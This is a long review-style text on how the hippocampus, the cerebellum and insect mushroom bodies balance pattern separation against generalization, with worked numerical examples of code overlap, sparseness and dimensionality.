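Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. *Tracking the flow of hippocampal computation* (Knierim and Neunuebel, 2016) reviews a 2004 experiment in which rats looked for food in boxes in different rooms. To measure the overlap between two rooms, the experimenters divided each cell's lower firing rate by its higher one and averaged the results over all cells. In CA3, the overlap between two familiar rooms was 0.11 to 0.14, about what unrelated firing would produce. In CA1 it was 0.36 to 0.42, well above the 0.26 to 0.28 expected by chance. The comparison with chance was necessary because fewer cells were active in CA3, which lowers overlap even between unrelated codes.

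The overlap in CA1 also depended on how similar the boxes were. It was 0.55 for identical boxes in two rooms, not far below the 0.63 to 0.66 for repeated visits to one room. It was 0.43 when the boxes differed in size, and 0.32 when they differed in both size and shape. The shape of the box made no difference in CA3.

Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2007), in *Pattern Separation in the Dentate Gyrus and CA3 of the Hippocampus*, made smaller changes to the environment. After their rats had become familiar with a square enclosure and a circular one, the experimenters moved the walls through five intermediate shapes while the distant landmarks stayed the same. According to *A Signature of Attractor Dynamics in the CA3 Region of the Hippocampus*, the smallest change of shape altered activity much more in the dentate gyrus than in CA3, but larger changes altered both about equally.

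These changes came mostly from cells that stayed active but fired at different rates. If two cells fire at 10 and 2 spikes per second in one shape and at 2 and 10 in another, the codes overlap by only 0.38, even though the same cells are active. When Leutgeb and colleagues made the environments more different, CA3 recruited new cells but the dentate gyrus did not. They concluded that the hippocampus separates patterns both by changing how the same dentate cells fire together and by switching to different cells in CA3.

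Leutgeb and colleagues saw CA3 activity change gradually as the enclosure's shape changed. If CA3 completes patterns, its activity might instead be expected to stay close to one stored code and then jump to the other. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* describes another experiment that did find a jump. In that experiment, the square and the circle at first also differed in color and texture, and four of six rats developed distinct CA1 codes for them. In those rats, the code for each intermediate shape matched either the square's or the circle's, and cells recorded together switched at the same point. The difference in training may explain why the results differ, since the rats in the second experiment had more reason to treat the two enclosures as different places.

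### Comparing the output with the input

A low overlap in the hippocampus does not by itself show that the hippocampus reduced it. If two events have codes that overlap by 0.3 in the dentate gyrus, the dentate gyrus has separated them if its inputs overlapped by 0.8, but has made them more alike if its inputs overlapped by 0.1. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Geometric Formulation of Pattern Separation and Evaluation of Existing Indices*, state the usual criterion for two inputs x and y and a circuit f as

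d(x, y) < d(f(x), f(y)),

where d is a measure of how different two patterns are.

The answer can depend on the choice of d. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) have a correlation of zero, but their normalized dot product is 0.5 because they share an active unit. Wang and colleagues also warn that a loss of information can look like separation on some common measures. A circuit that added random noise would make the codes for similar stimuli less alike, but it would also make the codes for two presentations of the same stimulus less alike. Experimenters therefore also need to know how much the code varies when the same stimulus is repeated.

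Knierim and Neunuebel compared inputs and outputs by putting two sets of cues in conflict. Rats ran around a circular track whose four quarters had different textures. A curtain with six landmarks surrounded the track. After the rats had trained for many days, the experimenters turned the track one way and the landmarks the other, creating a mismatch of 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. The table compares neural activity in the altered arrangement with activity in the familiar one.

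| Region | Cues that its code followed | Similarity to the familiar code |
|---|---|---|
| Medial entorhinal cortex | Landmarks | Fell gradually as the mismatch grew |
| Lateral entorhinal cortex | Track, weakly | Low at every mismatch |
| Dentate gyrus | Track, in a minority of cells | High at 45 degrees, then almost none |
| CA3 | Track | Clear at every mismatch |

The code in the dentate gyrus changed more than the code in the medial entorhinal cortex, as pattern separation requires. CA3 kept a coherent code aligned with the track. The strong signal from the medial entorhinal cortex followed the landmarks instead, so CA3 apparently reconstructed its code from weak signals in its other inputs. Knierim and Neunuebel regard this as pattern completion and argue that the same mechanism lets CA3 generalize between similar situations.

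They propose that CA3 makes codes more alike when its inputs differ a little and less alike when they differ a lot. The dentate gyrus would increase even small differences, while CA1 would roughly preserve the differences it receives. One circuit could then both generalize and discriminate, depending on the size of the change. The track experiment tested the CA3 prediction only for small differences. The evidence for large differences comes from studies that moved rats to different rooms but did not make the same measurements of the input.

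Experiments on mice support a division between separation in the dentate gyrus and completion in CA3. *Dentate Gyrus NMDA Receptors Mediate Rapid Pattern Separation in the Hippocampal Network* (2007) describes mice in which only the granule cells lacked a receptor that connections need in order to change with learning. The mice learned to fear a place where they had received a shock, but had trouble telling it from a similar one. Their CA3 cells also changed their firing rates less between the two places. *Memory, modelling and Marr* recounts an experiment that removed the receptor from CA3 instead. Those mice had difficulty recalling a location when only one of the usual cues remained.

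Other findings complicate this division. *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons* notes that some cells in the earlier dentate recordings probably do not send signals to CA3. It also reports that individual CA3 cells make the timing of similar inputs more distinct, although the population as a whole could still complete patterns.

Deng, Mayford and Gage (2013), in *Selection of distinct populations of dentate granule cells in response to inputs*, found that a new environment activated a new group of granule cells in mice. Recalling an earlier experience preferentially reactivated the CA1 cells that had been active during learning, but not the granule cells. The granule cell result is hard to reconcile with Knierim and Neunuebel's assumption that the same granule cells help reactivate a memory when an animal returns to a familiar place.

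Different parts of CA3 may also have different functions. *A process analysis of the CA3 subregion of the hippocampus* attributes distinct codes for two visually identical environments to the part closest to the dentate gyrus, while the coherent codes in the track experiments came largely from the far end. Kong, Zabeh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Recurrent Connectivity Shapes Spatial Coding in Hippocampal CA3 Subregions*, with stable, generalized codes near the dentate gyrus and changeable, context-specific ones farther away. The studies used different tasks and recording methods, and it is unclear which difference explains the reversal.

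### Similar pictures and brain imaging

In *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampal CA3 and Dentate Gyrus*, Bakker, Kirwan and colleagues (2008) looked for pattern separation in 18 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The participants saw pictures of everyday objects one at a time and judged whether each object belonged indoors or outdoors. Each picture was new, an exact repetition, or a lure, which was a slightly different picture of an object shown within about the previous 30 trials. The series included 144 sets of similar pictures.

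In most of the regions that Bakker and colleagues examined, activity was weaker when a picture was repeated. If a region treated a lure as the earlier picture, its activity should also be weaker for the lure. They measured this with the score

(first presentation − lure)/(first presentation − repetition),

which is 0 if the response to a lure is the same as to a new picture, and 1 if it is the same as to a repetition. The score was 0.15 in a combined region made up of CA3 and the dentate gyrus, which the scanner could not resolve separately. In CA1, the entorhinal cortex and the other areas it ranged from 0.59 to 0.83.

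The result fits pattern separation, but the experiment measured the total activity of each region, not the overlap between codes. The same neurons might have responded to both the original and the lure, firing more strongly at the lure because it was new. Bakker and colleagues found this explanation less plausible, mainly because animal recordings had shown changes in the code itself. They also acknowledged that the differences might have arisen elsewhere in the brain and been passed on to CA3 and the dentate gyrus. *Pattern separation involves regions beyond the hippocampus in non-demented elderly individuals* reports that areas outside the hippocampus are involved in a similar task.

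Imaging studies can instead compare patterns of activity across many small volumes of tissue, called voxels. This comes closer to measuring overlap, but each voxel contains thousands of neurons. If half of them respond only to one picture and the other half only to another, the voxel may give the same signal for both. Two pictures can therefore produce similar fMRI patterns even if they activate separate groups of neurons. Different patterns show that activity differed somewhere, but not in which neurons.

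The lure task also has a purely behavioral version, in which people say whether each picture is old, similar or new. It measures how well they discriminate, but not how they do it. Someone who correctly calls a picture similar may have recalled the original and compared the two, which requires pattern completion. Evidence from brain damage helps connect the behavior to the dentate gyrus. *Pattern separation and pattern completion* (Ngo, Michelmann and colleagues, 2020) cites the case of a person with selective damage to this region who was impaired at telling lures from the original pictures.

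Ngo and colleagues object to a common way of scoring the task, in which correct rejections of lures count as separation and mistaken recognitions count as completion. This scoring builds a trade-off into the measurement, because one process appears to improve whenever the other gets worse. They measured completion separately, by having people learn combinations of a scene, an animal and an object. If a person who remembers one link in a combination also tends to remember its other links, they are recovering the memory as a whole.

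Lure scores also depend on the pictures and on what happens during the test. Morales‐Calva, Velgekar and Leal (2025), in *Greater Interference From Multiple Exposures During Memory Retrieval Drives More Memorable and Forgettable Experiences*, tested 50 people on both an exact repetition and a lure of each studied picture, and 52 people on only one or the other. The extra exposure improved lure discrimination for pictures that most people remember easily and worsened it for pictures that most people forget. A change in the score is therefore weak evidence of a change in hippocampal overlap unless researchers also measure brain activity.

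### Learning that moves codes apart

Favila, Chanales and Kuhl (2016), in *Experience-dependent hippocampal pattern differentiation prevents interference during subsequent learning*, measured both overlap and later interference. They taught 18 people to associate 48 scenes with faces. The scenes formed 24 similar pairs, such as two castles. In half of the pairs each scene had its own face, and in the other half both scenes had the same face. Participants saw another 12 pairs without faces. The next day, after refresher training, they viewed all the scenes in a scanner.

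Favila and colleagues scored each pair of scenes by correlating the two scenes' voxel patterns and subtracting the average correlation between scenes from different pairs. A score of zero means that the patterns for two paired castles are no more alike than those for a castle and an unrelated scene. In the hippocampus, the score was above zero for pairs shown without faces, about zero for pairs with different faces, and below zero for pairs with the same face. Visual areas showed no such effect of learning.

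The hippocampal codes for similar scenes paired with the same face moved apart, even though the task didn't require people to tell those scenes apart. This is surprising because overlap is useful when stimuli require the same response, as in the two-stimulus example and Rumelhart's network. The codes for similar scenes even became less alike than those for unrelated scenes, whereas ordinary pattern separation would stop once the two were equally different. Favila and colleagues suggest that learning specifically pushed apart memories that were active together. However, part of the change in the score came from unrelated scenes becoming more alike.

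After the scan, participants learned to associate each scene with a new object. Their most common mistake was to choose the object that belonged to the other scene in the pair. They made this mistake less often for pairs with lower hippocampal overlap, while overlap in the visual areas did not predict it. Overlap was not the only influence on learning, because people learned the objects better when the two scenes had previously been associated with different faces, even though overlap was, if anything, lower for pairs with the same face. The experiment did not test generalization, so it does not show whether lower overlap made generalization worse.

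In 2025, Weinan Sun, Johan Winnubst and colleagues tracked thousands of individual CA1 neurons over many sessions while mice learned to collect rewards on two virtual tracks. The tracks looked almost the same except for an early visual cue, which indicated which of two later positions would provide the reward. At first, corresponding positions on the two tracks produced similar activity. As the mice collected rewards more efficiently, the activity patterns for these positions became less correlated in stages, until they were almost orthogonal. The patterns for similar-looking positions within each track also became more distinct.

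Sun and colleagues reproduced the main stages of this change with a hidden Markov model, which can assign different internal states to places that look alike. A recurrent network also reproduced them if connections between cells that were active together grew stronger. Standard sequence models trained by gradient descent, including transformers, did not naturally develop orthogonal codes, so the result depends on how a system learns as well as on the task. The mice could still adapt when the task changed, and their neural activity suggested that they reused what they had learned about its structure. Low overlap between the codes for individual positions therefore did not prevent this transfer. Because the recordings came only from CA1, they do not show whether CA1 separated the codes itself or received separated codes from CA3 or the entorhinal cortex.

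### Whether better discrimination needs more dimensions

Theorists usually assume that the dentate gyrus separates patterns by spreading them over more cells and more dimensions. The brain might instead discard what similar stimuli have in common. Suppose two pictures have the codes (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Removing the first dimension leaves 0.2 and −0.2, which point in opposite directions. The distance between the codes is still 0.4, so this step alone does not make them easier to tell apart in noise. But if the brain then amplifies the remaining activity to its original total before more noise arrives, the codes can become about five times as far apart. The drawback is that the code no longer contains the features the pictures share.

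*A compressed code for memory discrimination* tests this idea with 1,152 pairs of originals and lures from five existing data sets. Zhou and colleagues passed the images through several neural networks and estimated how much information would be lost by compressing one image of a pair into the other. Estimated loss correlated with ease of discrimination at 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that represented visual features and at 0.09 to 0.19 for those that represented meaning. In a related analysis of individual performance, they found the effect in 21 of 24 tests.

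These correlations may not show that compression helps. The estimate of loss came from distances between the codes of the original and the lure, so pairs with greater estimated loss may have been less alike to begin with. A different measure of loss, taken from networks trained to reconstruct individual images, did not predict which pairs were easy. People also did worse with images for which these networks discarded more information per unit of reconstruction error. So even if some compression helps, too much seems to remove the details that distinguish a lure from the original.

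The study's mathematical argument has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring the similarity of two codes by their mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. If A, B and C are successive stages of processing, then

I_A ≥ I_B ≥ I_C,

since processing cannot add information that was missing from its input. By this measure, any stage that loses information about what two stimuli share appears to separate them, even if it merely adds noise. This is the confusion that Wang and colleagues warn about.

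Zhou and colleagues provided more direct evidence from brain scans of 48 people. They found fewer dimensions and less information in the codes of two higher visual areas, CA1, and the combined region of CA3 and the dentate gyrus, and they linked these changes to lure discrimination. This counts against the idea that better discrimination always needs a higher-dimensional code. It does not rule out expansion in the dentate gyrus, because neurons can vary in many ways that cancel out when a scanner combines their signals.

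### Neurons that respond to concepts

Recordings from single neurons in people come from patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the hippocampus and nearby areas that responded to very different pictures of the same person. One responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to photographs of many other people. These neurons are now called concept cells, and some also respond to the person's written or spoken name.

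Quian Quiroga argued in 2020 that these findings are inconsistent with pattern separation in the human hippocampus. If the hippocampus gave each experience a separate code, a neuron that responded to a friend in one situation would often not respond to that friend in another. He proposed instead that a memory links the groups of neurons that represent its concepts, and that related concepts share some neurons. In a 2015 experiment, neurons that responded to a person began to respond to a place after patients learned to associate the two. On this view, the overlap stores the association, so removing the overlap would remove part of the memory.

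Nanthia Suthana, Arne Ekstrom, Michael Yassa and Craig Stark defended pattern separation in a 2021 reply. The recordings had mostly tested whether neurons respond to one person across different pictures, not whether they respond differently to two similar events. It is also hard to tell whether a patient's electrode is in the dentate gyrus, CA3 or CA1. Separation in the dentate gyrus is compatible with more general codes in later stages, much as CA1 in rats preserved similarities between rooms while CA3 did not.

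Later recordings have supported both sides. In 2023 Luca Kolibius and colleagues reported hippocampal neurons that were active when patients learned a particular combination of pictures and again when they recalled it. The neurons seemed to respond to the combination and not to any one picture. But in 2025 Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had patients learn two stories about the same person or landmark, and found that neurons responded to that person or landmark in much the same way in both stories.

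Both results could be right. Suppose neurons that represent concepts account for 95% of the squared length of each memory's code, and neurons specific to one event account for the other 5%. Two memories with the same concepts would then overlap by 0.95. With noise of σ = 0.1 in each unit, the linear readout from the two-stimulus example would still distinguish them with an error rate of about 6%. Event-specific neurons would also be easy to miss. If 1% of neurons responded only to a given event, a random sample of 50 neurons would include none of them about 60% of the time.

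## How many neurons should respond to each stimulus, 1969 to 2025

Several brain circuits spread signals from a few input fibers over a much larger layer of neurons, called the expansion layer. The coding level is the fraction of these neurons that are active for a typical stimulus, and a code is sparse when this fraction is low. Early theories favored sparse codes because they give similar stimuli distinct sets of active neurons. Later work found that a code can be too sparse and that some tasks call for a dense one.

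### Recoding in the cerebellum

The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement. Signals enter along mossy fibers, pass to very small neurons called granule cells, and converge on Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, report that in the cat about 7,000 mossy fibers and 200,000 granule cells supply a single Purkinje cell.

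David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that granule cells recode their inputs so that a Purkinje cell can learn separate responses to similar situations. Each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibers. Suppose it fires only if all four are active. Suppose also that two situations activate equally many mossy fibers and have 80% of them in common. A granule cell that fires in the first situation then fires in the second with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so the two situations share only 41% of their active granule cells.

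Very few granule cells fire if each needs all four of its inputs to be active. If 10% of mossy fibers are active, all four inputs to a granule cell are active one time in 10,000, so only about 20 of the 200,000 cells fire. In Marr's theory, inhibitory neurons keep the number of active cells fairly steady by adjusting how many active inputs a granule cell needs.

The Purkinje cell acts much like the linear readout in the two-stimulus example. Marr thought learning strengthened its connections from the active granule cells, while Albus thought learning weakened them.

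### Units that respond to combinations

A granule cell that needs several inputs at once has mixed selectivity: it responds to a combination of variables and not to one variable alone. A linear readout needs such units for some tasks. Suppose an animal should approach a red light and avoid a green one in the morning, and do the opposite in the evening. If some units respond only to color and others only to the time of day, the four codes satisfy

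(red, morning) + (green, evening) = (red, evening) + (green, morning),

because each side contains every color and every time once. A linear readout must therefore give both pairs the same total output, so it cannot give +1 to both situations on the left and −1 to both on the right. Units that simply add color and time together do not help, since their activity obeys the same equation. A unit with a threshold that fires only for red in the morning breaks it.

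A readout that relied only on such units could learn any response to each of the four situations, but it could not generalize from one to another.

### What a threshold does to similarity

A circuit can produce many different mixtures without learning, by connecting its neurons at random. Suppose each unit in the expansion layer has random positive and negative connections from the inputs, and switches on if its total input exceeds a threshold. With many inputs, the totals for two stimuli follow a Gaussian distribution and have the same correlation as the input patterns.

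If the correlation is ρ and half the units switch on for each stimulus, the probability that a unit switches on for both is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. For ρ = 0.8, this is 0.398. Subtracting the 0.25 expected by chance and dividing by the variance of a unit's activity, which is also 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.59 between the two codes. Correlation is more useful than overlap here because two unrelated codes with half their units active have an overlap of 0.5 by chance.

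Raising the threshold lowers the correlation further. It also narrows the range of stimuli each unit responds to, so the coding level is closely related to tuning width. The table shows the effect on two pairs of inputs, one correlated at 0.8 and the other at 0.4.

| Coding level | Active units shared, inputs correlated at 0.8 | Correlation of those codes | Correlation of codes, inputs correlated at 0.4 |
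|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 38% | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Reducing the share of neurons that respond from 50% to 1% lowers the correlation by 37% for the more similar pair and by 70% for the less similar one. If the more similar pair is two noisy versions of one stimulus and the less similar pair is two different stimuli, the sparse code makes it easier to tell the different stimuli apart but harder to recognize the noisy versions as the same stimulus.

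### The best coding level for noisy stimuli

In 2013 Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi examined this trade-off in a network whose inputs combined two sources, such as a stimulus and its context. Each source had its own group of input neurons, which connected randomly to a layer of threshold units, and a linear readout learned to classify the combinations. The inputs it had to discriminate could differ only in context. Barak and colleagues used "generalization" to mean only responding the same way to noisy variations of one input, not making inferences about a clearly new stimulus.

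The two effects can be separated in a calculation for the simplest kind of readout, which adds up the codes of all the stimuli it has learned, each multiplied by its required answer of +1 or −1. When a noisy version of a learned stimulus appears, the readout's output has a correct part, proportional to the correlation c₁ between the noisy code and the stored one. Other stored stimuli add interference. If k of them are similar to the test stimulus, and their codes have a correlation of c₂ with the noisy code, they contribute a variance of kc₂² when the required answers are random. Chance overlaps with the remaining stimuli add about P/M, where P is the number of learned stimuli and M is the number of units. The probability of a wrong answer is then roughly

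H(c₁/√(kc₂² + P/M)),

where H(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. Generalization enters through c₁ and discrimination through c₂. A sparser code lowers both, while the chance overlaps stay about the same or grow.

Suppose the readout has learned 100 combinations, and each shares one source with four others. Noise flips 10% of the binary inputs, so a noisy combination has a correlation of 0.8 with its original and 0.4 with each of the four similar ones. The next table gives the resulting error rates. They include a correction because chance overlaps vary more in sparse codes.

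| Units in the expansion layer | 50% active | 10% active | 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 24% | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 15% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 8% | 3% |

With 1,000 units, the best of the three coding levels is 10% of units active. A small layer does slightly better with half its units active, because it has too few units to average out chance overlaps. A very large layer averages them out, leaving mainly interference between similar stimuli, which a sparse code reduces.

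Barak and colleagues also found that the best coding level depends on the task, but it was close to 10% in all the situations they considered realistic. The optimum appears to vary more in the table, partly because the readout used there only adds up codes. A readout that corrects its errors can cancel much of the interference from similar stimuli, which makes extreme sparseness less useful.

### Noise and wiring

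Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky showed in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (2014) that random connections amplify noise in the inputs even when the coding level is well chosen, and that the amplification grows as the code becomes sparser. In the random network described above, two versions of a stimulus with an input correlation of 0.98 have codes correlated at 0.87 if half the units are active, and at 0.79 if 1% are. The codes differ more than the inputs because a small change in input can switch a unit close to its threshold completely on or off.

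Adding more units does not remove this problem or the overlaps that come from the inputs themselves, since a large layer with few input fibers receives the same limited information many times over. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that connections adapted to the groups of stimuli an animal encounters can reduce both problems, and that very sparse codes work well with such connections.

The number of inputs each neuron receives also matters. In 2017 Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated how many inputs per neuron give the expansion layer the highest dimensionality, meaning the most independent directions in which its activity can vary. Their results matched the anatomy of two circuits, in which granule cells have about four inputs and the fly's odor-coding Kenyon cells have about seven.

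Odor signals reach the 2,000 or so Kenyon cells through 51 input channels. If each cell took just one channel, many cells would be duplicates. With seven channels per cell, there are about 116 million possible combinations, so random wiring rarely produces duplicates. Two such cells share about one channel on average. If each received 25 channels, they would share about 12, and their activity would rise and fall together more often.

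The locust has a very different arrangement. In Jortner (2013), in *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, the model describes about 800 projection neurons, which carry odor signals, and 50,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell receives connections from about half of the projection neurons. If the probability of a connection is c and there are N projection neurons, the lists of inputs to two Kenyon cells differ on average in

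2Nc(1 − c)

places. This is largest at c = 1/2, where two locust cells differ in 400 of their 800 possible inputs. The result seems to contradict the case for few inputs, but it counts differences between wiring lists and ignores how strongly the cells' activity is correlated. Two locust cells also share about 200 inputs. If the projection neurons fire independently, the total inputs to the two cells therefore have a correlation of about 0.5. Inhibition that subtracts the average activity of the projection neurons could remove this shared part, and then dense wiring would do less harm.

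Jortner cites measurements suggesting that a locust Kenyon cell fires when about 100 of its inputs are active at once. If this threshold were fixed, the coding level would be very sensitive to the strength of the input. When 20% of the 800 projection neurons fire, a Kenyon cell receives 80 active inputs on average, and only about 1% of Kenyon cells reach the threshold. When 25% fire, the average is 100, and about half do. A circuit can keep its code sparse for both weak and strong odors only if the threshold or the inhibition adapts.

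### Why smooth tasks favor denser codes

Most of these theories dealt with stimuli whose answers were arbitrary. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues, against a near-consensus, that sparse coding has drawbacks as well as benefits, and describes its lower capacity for generalization as especially problematic. It also says that much of the learning speed and memory capacity that others had attributed to sparseness can come from inhibitory neurons and from silent synapses, which have no effect until learning activates them.

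Recordings also began to conflict with Marr and Albus's theories, as several studies since 2017 have found many granule cells active at once when animals move or receive sensory signals. Xie and colleagues argue that the cerebellum may need dense codes because controlling a movement differs from sorting random stimuli. To move an arm accurately, for instance, the brain must predict where the arm will be a moment later, and similar positions and speeds usually lead to similar outcomes.

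Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in model networks whose units had random connections and a common threshold. Above the threshold, a unit's activity grew in proportion to its input. In the first task, a network with 10,000 units learned to assign 1,000 random patterns to two categories and then classified noisy versions of them. It made the fewest errors when less than 10% of the units were active. The best coding level stayed below 10% when they changed the number of patterns, the amount of noise or the number of dimensions in which the patterns varied.

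In the second task, a network with 200,000 units learned a continuous function of stimuli that varied in three dimensions. It learned from 30 examples and had to predict the function's value at new points. The best codes were much denser for functions that changed slowly from one stimulus to the next than for functions that changed quickly, and the difference was greatest when there were few examples. This task measures generalization in the broader sense, because the test stimuli are new rather than noisy copies of old ones.

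Part of the explanation is how similar the stimuli are to each other. As in the rules-and-facts model, random patterns with many dimensions are nearly unrelated. Their typical correlation is about 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions, so it is 0.07 for 200 dimensions and 0.45 for five. Only two features of the similarity function therefore matter in the first task, namely how alike the code makes unrelated stimuli and how alike it makes noisy versions of one stimulus. In a space with few dimensions, stimuli have every degree of similarity, so the whole function matters.

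A network with a dense code predicts the answer for a new stimulus using the answers it learned for a wide range of neighboring stimuli. This works well when the answer changes slowly from one stimulus to the next, for much the same reason that Hinton and colleagues expected coarse codes to suit spatial tasks. If the answer changes quickly, a sparse code that relies on close neighbors does better.

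The theory makes this precise by splitting the function into components that vary slowly or quickly across the stimulus space, much as a sound consists of low and high frequencies. Each component has a strength c in the function and a weight λ in the similarity function of the code. The expected error on new stimuli is proportional to the sum over components of

c²/(1 + Cλ)²,

where C is the same for every component and grows with the amount of training data. The network therefore learns the components with the largest weights most easily. Dense codes put more of their weight on slow components, while sparse codes spread it more evenly.

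For example, suppose a dense code gives weights of 0.8 to one slow component and 0.2 to one fast component, while a sparse code gives 0.5 to each. If C is 10 for both codes, the dense code leaves 1.2% of a slow function and 11% of a fast function unexplained, while the sparse code leaves 2.8% of either. Which code generalizes better therefore depends on how smooth the function is.

Random categories are the extreme case of a function that changes quickly, because even very similar stimuli may require opposite answers. Earlier studies mainly used this kind of task, so their results favored sparse codes. Xie and colleagues suggest that different regions of the cerebellum may adjust their coding levels to different tasks. This proposal fits the contrast between dense activity in granule cells and sparse activity in the fly's Kenyon cells, although these circuits differ in many other ways. Dense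 activity can still vary along many dimensions, as Frederic Lanore and colleagues found in 2021 when they recorded from the axons of granule cells in behaving mice.

### Making a fly's odor code denser

The fly allows a direct test because experimenters can change its coding level. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* describes one set of experiments in which odors activated, on average, 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells. A large inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), helps keep the percentage of active Kenyon cells low. Kenyon cells excite APL, and it inhibits them.

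When a fly receives a shock together with an odor, a burst of dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to output neurons that drive approach. The fly then avoids that odor, and it avoids a new odor to the extent that the new odor activates the same Kenyon cells.

In 2014 Andrew Lin and colleagues disrupted the feedback between the Kenyon cells and the APL neuron in flies. More Kenyon cells responded to each odor, and the codes for different odors became more correlated. The flies could still learn to discriminate between dissimilar odors, but no longer between similar ones.

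The random network shows why dissimilar odors might remain easy to tell apart when the coding level rises. Suppose it rises from 10% to 50%, and training completely silences the connections from the cells that responded to the punished odor. A similar odor, with an input correlation of 0.8, keeps 44% of its drive to the approach neurons at the lower coding level but only 20% at the higher one. An unrelated odor keeps 90% at the lower level and 50% at the higher one. Since the punished odor keeps none, the unrelated odor at the higher level still differs from it slightly more than the similar odor did at the lower level.

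Blocking inhibition changes how strongly Kenyon cells respond as well as how much their responses overlap, so the experiment does not isolate overlap as the cause. However, other findings in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* also suggest that overlap impairs discrimination. Flies are worse at discriminating odors whose Kenyon cell codes overlap more. Increasing the number of inputs to each Kenyon cell increases the cells' activity and makes flies worse at telling similar odors apart.

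These results concern discrimination, but a fly also benefits from some overlap between odor codes. A natural odor is usually a mixture whose composition varies, so a memory that applied to only one exact mixture would be of little use. Overlap between Kenyon cell codes partly reflects how similar the odors are, and some food-related channels connect to the same cells more often than expected by chance, which should help a fly generalize between foods. One output neuron responds to novel odors, but less strongly to those that resemble an odor the fly has already met.

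Kenyon cells also vary in reliability. About 5% to 10% respond to a given odor every time, while about 20% respond only sometimes. Two very similar odors may activate nearly the same reliable cells, and the unreliable cells may provide more of the information that distinguishes the odors. Models suggest that responses vary more from trial to trial when fewer than 10% of cells are active, which is another reason for a code not to be extremely sparse.

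### Discriminating or generalizing from the same memory

The coding level does not determine what a fly will do in a particular test. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* describes larvae that discriminated between two similar odors after training with both, one rewarded and the other not, but generalized between them after training with only the rewarded odor. Jenkins and Harrison found much the same behavior in pigeons trained with tones.

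After the same training, adult flies can both distinguish two similar odors and generalize between them. Experimenters paired an odor A with artificial activation of neurons that signal punishment, and presented a similar odor, A′, without that activation. In a direct choice between the two, the flies preferred A′. But when choosing between A′ and an unrelated odor, they avoided A′. They also generalized from A to A′ if they encountered the two odors at separate times.

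The transition from one odor to the other may explain this. Some Kenyon cells fire when an odor begins and others when it ends. Dopamine weakens the output of Kenyon cells that fired before it arrived and strengthens the output of those that fire afterward. After A is paired with punishment, its "on" cells therefore drive approach less and its "off" cells drive it more. When a fly moves from A to A′, A's off cells push it toward approach, which does not happen when it moves the other way. When A′ appears alone or next to an unrelated odor, this push is absent, and the weakened cells shared by A and A′ make the fly avoid A′. The fly can therefore discriminate between the two odors when they are side by side and still generalize between them otherwise.

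### Learning inside the expansion layer

Marr and Albus placed learning at the output of the expansion layer and treated the layer itself as fixed. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the input connections of granule cells and Kenyon cells also change with experience. Such changes can alter the overlap between responses to particular stimuli, and so the trade-off for those stimuli, without changing the coding level of the whole layer.

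Strong activity tends to strengthen a granule cell's inputs, and weaker activity tends to weaken them. In anesthetized rodents, touching the face weakened connections from mossy fibers to granule cells, but strengthened them when a drug blocked inhibition. The inhibition that keeps the code sparse therefore also influences which inputs grow stronger. Rudelt and colleagues suggest that this could make the cells' responses more sharply tuned and less redundant.

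In insects, reward and punishment also affect the Kenyon cell layer. After a fly forms a long-term memory of a rewarded odor, more input sites in this layer respond to that odor, while long-term memory of a punished odor increases the number of Kenyon cells that respond. In honeybees and leaf-cutting ants, the input sites become denser after such learning and less dense after exposure to harmless stimuli.

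Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that sparse wiring is best when input connections stay random, but dense wiring becomes advantageous if feedback about the correct answer can adjust those connections, because learning can then select from more inputs to each cell.

A larger response to a trained odor should make the odor easier to recognize in noise, but its effect on discrimination depends on which cells join the response. Suppose two odors each activate 100 cells, 50 of them shared, and learning adds 20 cells to the first odor's response. The overlap between the two responses, measured by cosine similarity, falls from 0.50 to 0.46 if the new cells don't respond to the second odor and rises to 0.64 if they do.

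## The dimensionality of cortical codes and how learning changes it, 2013 to 2026

In the cerebellum and the fly's brain, learning can change how much the codes for particular stimuli overlap. Researchers studying the cerebral cortex have asked whether learning also raises or lowers dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the activity of a population of neurons varies. A high-dimensional code lets a linear readout distinguish stimuli in many ways, but a low-dimensional code usually makes it easier to extend a response from some stimuli to others.

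### How many rules a readout can follow

The animal in the earlier example sees a red or green light in the morning or evening, and either approaches or avoids it. There are 16 possible rules, because each of the four situations can call for either response. If the four codes lie along a line, a linear readout with a threshold can implement 8 of them. If the codes form a square, it can implement 14. The other two are the exclusive-or rule, under which the animal approaches only red in the morning and green in the evening, and the same rule with the responses swapped. If one corner moves out of the plane, the codes span three dimensions and the readout can implement all 16.

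The difference grows quickly with the number of situations. For 24 situations there are 16.8 million rules. Without noise, a readout can implement all of them if the codes span 23 dimensions, but only about 0.5% if the codes span five.

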